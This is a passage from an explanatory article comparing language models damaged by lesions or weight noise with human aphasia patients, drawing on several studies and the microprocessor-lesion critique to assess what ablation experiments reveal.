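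When the researchers asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with the Broca lesion answered only "Yes". OLMo with the Wernicke lesion answered "You are not an AI model." After random damage of the same size, replies were still sensible. The targeted lesions also lowered scores more than random damage did on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test that scores the severity of aphasia from 0 to 100.

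This test shows that the damage impaired language, but a single severity score cannot show which type of aphasia the errors resemble. In OLMo, the scores for the two lesions fell to similar levels. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster, but that is only a difference in severity. The evidence for two distinct patterns of speech comes mainly from the example replies, all to one question. A separate classifier assigned 80 to 95 per cent of outputs to the intended type, but those outputs came from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the damaged models.

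Because of how the components were chosen, the result could also have a simpler explanation. Training acts most strongly on components that have a large influence on the output, whatever the training text, so damaging them would do more harm than damaging random components even if they had nothing to do with aphasia. Wang and colleagues could test this by training another copy of the model on ordinary conversation and damaging the components that rank highest for conversation.

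### Comparing symptoms one by one

Roll and colleagues argue that labels such as "Broca's aphasia" are too broad, because people with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms. They therefore compared damaged models and people on individual symptoms, such as leaving out grammatical words, inventing words and drifting off topic.

The researchers used five models with about one billion parameters each. Each lesion damaged one of the seven weight matrices in a single layer (four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part). The researchers set a random quarter, half or three quarters of that matrix's weights to zero, or all of them. They made 2,528 lesions and collected 112,426 outputs from the damaged models, in response to prompts that asked them to describe a scene, answer questions or repeat something. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the symptoms in each output and in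 6,000 human texts, 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

All the symptoms appeared in the models, but at very different rates:

| Symptom | Human texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

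The human figures include the people without aphasia, so the first three differences would probably be larger for patients alone. The models may have produced more loops partly because they always output the most probable next word, which makes loops more common whether or not a model is damaged.

Symptoms also combined differently in people and in models. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language experts had marked by hand, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, and three did in models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 fitted the description of a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model outputs did.

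The location of the damage had a small effect. Lesions in feed-forward parts led to somewhat more vague, formulaic or off-topic output than lesions in attention. Grammatical symptoms were most common after damage to the earliest layers. Symptoms that resemble pronunciation trouble, such as false starts and repeated attempts at a word, peaked about 60 per cent of the way through the model. Roll and colleagues suggest that later layers may contribute more to producing the text than to determining its content.

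They conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and do not arise in just any system whose language breaks down. This detailed comparison could have supported shared mechanisms but mostly counts against them. Zeroing one matrix in one layer is a very specific kind of damage, though, and Yang and colleagues looked for a different kind that might bring the models closer to people.

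### Matching individual patients

Yang and colleagues compared models and people on picture naming. They used LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, and data from 278 people with aphasia after a stroke. The patients had named 175 pictures, and each response falls into one of seven categories:

| Category | Example response to a picture of a butterfly |
|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly |
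| Related in meaning | moth |
| Related in sound | buttercup |
| Related in both | dragonfly |
| Unrelated word | table |
| Invented word | flitterfly |
| No response | silence, or a description instead of a name |

The researchers disturbed the model's weights instead of removing them:

new weight = old weight × (1 + random number)

The random numbers averaged zero, with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Even the lowest level of noise was strong enough to reverse the sign of almost one in five of the weights it affected. The researchers varied the noise level, the layer and the proportion of the layer's units affected, which gave 4,000 settings. They ran each setting 50 times with different random choices, making 200,000 damaged models.

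For each patient, the researchers looked for a damaged model with a similar number of responses in each of seven categories. They counted a category as matched if the difference was within a tolerance based on how much scores vary when people take the test twice. For 79.5 per cent of patients, at least one damaged model matched in all seven.

| Damaged models considered for each patient | At least six categories matched | All seven matched |
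|---|---|---|
| Best of all 200,000 | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Best of the 4,000 settings, one run each (average) | 90.9% | 65.9% |
| Median of the 50 runs at the patient's best setting | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Best of five settings drawn at random | 34.9% | – |
| One setting drawn at random | 13.4% | – |

The table shows how much the result depends on the search. Only 37.4 per cent of patients had a best setting that matched all seven categories in a typical run. Considering just five random settings instead of one raised the rate of six-category matches from 13.4 to 34.9 per cent. A baseline for chance matches would have to search as many random error profiles as there were damaged models.

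Yang and colleagues compared five real settings with five artificial profiles based on the model's error rates. The real settings matched 34.9 per cent of patients on at least six categories, and the artificial profiles matched 25.8 per cent. For matches on at least five categories, the percentages were almost the same. Yang and colleagues take the six-category difference as evidence that the model's errors occur in realistic combinations. It is unclear what that difference measures, however, because the artificial profiles ignore correlations between categories according to the main text but preserve them according to the supplement.

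Some categories are also easy to match. On average, only 1.6 of a patient's 175 responses resembled the target in both sound and meaning, so a model that never made this error would match many patients on that category. The seven counts always add up to 175, so a model that matches six of them exactly must also match the seventh.

The errors the model could not reproduce are more informative. Patients whose main error was to say a similar-sounding word did so for about 38 per cent of the pictures. The model did this in at most 8.4 per cent of its responses, even with noise in the most susceptible layer. It often produced non-words that resembled the target, but rarely a real word that sounded like it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the model stores words. A person looking for "butterfly" can say "buttercup" because the brain also organises words by sound, while a language model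 learns from text and does not organise them this way.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings of the three aphasia studies conflict less than their conclusions do. Wang and colleagues compared severity scores and a few replies, which leave out most of the differences that Roll and colleagues measured. Roll and colleagues asked whether damaged models typically resemble patients, whereas Yang and colleagues asked whether any damaged model resembles a given patient. Both answers can be right, and Roll and colleagues themselves found that some lesions look fairly human when selected for that resemblance.

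The tasks also differ. Picture naming allows only one-word answers, so it cannot show repetition loops, missing grammatical words or drift away from the topic. A damaged model could make exactly the same naming errors as a patient and still produce text that is very different from the patient's speech.

Yang and colleagues could check how meaningful their matches are by using half of the pictures to choose a damaged model for each patient and the other half to test it. A harder test would be whether the same model also predicts how well the patient repeats or understands sentences. They have not tested other tasks, and they say that similar errors do not imply similar mechanisms.

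### Damage to a machine with a known design

All these studies assume that damaging a part reveals what it does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this assumption on a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers, and treated three video games as its behaviours. Then they removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

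The chip has no separate parts for *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. Its transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, and the games happen to depend on them in different ways. Removing certain transistors therefore stopped only *Donkey Kong*, and removing others stopped only *Space Invaders*. By the logic of neuropsychology, this is a double dissociation, and it would wrongly suggest that the chip has a separate part for each game.

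The same could be true of the neurons that Han and colleagues found. Neurons whose loss harms only physical reasoning might carry out a general operation that the study's other tasks don't need. This is less likely with 46 tasks than with three games, but still possible. To find out what the neurons compute, a researcher would have to predict how changing their values changes the output, as in the causal abstraction tests Millière proposes.

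Removing a part can also cause harm unrelated to its function. Suppose a unit's value is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and later layers may respond unpredictably. Setting it to 5 removes the information it carried but keeps the state closer to normal. Han and colleagues got similar results using zeros, averages and values from other prompts, so this problem probably doesn't explain their findings. Roll and colleagues also found similar symptoms when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero.

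The opposite problem is that removing an important part may do no visible harm, because other parts can make up for it. When Roll and colleagues moved from one-billion-parameter models to a seven-billion-parameter model, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and removing pairs of components had very little effect. Symptoms returned when they damaged several layers at once. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in one of the feed-forward matrices across those layers caused repetition loops in 41 per cent of outputs. The same damage to the matrices that compute the keys for attention caused loops in only 2 per cent.

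Testing the parts of a large model one at a time can therefore make all of them look unnecessary, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A model with 32 layers of seven matrices each has 224 parts, which form 24,976 pairs and about 1.8 million groups of three.
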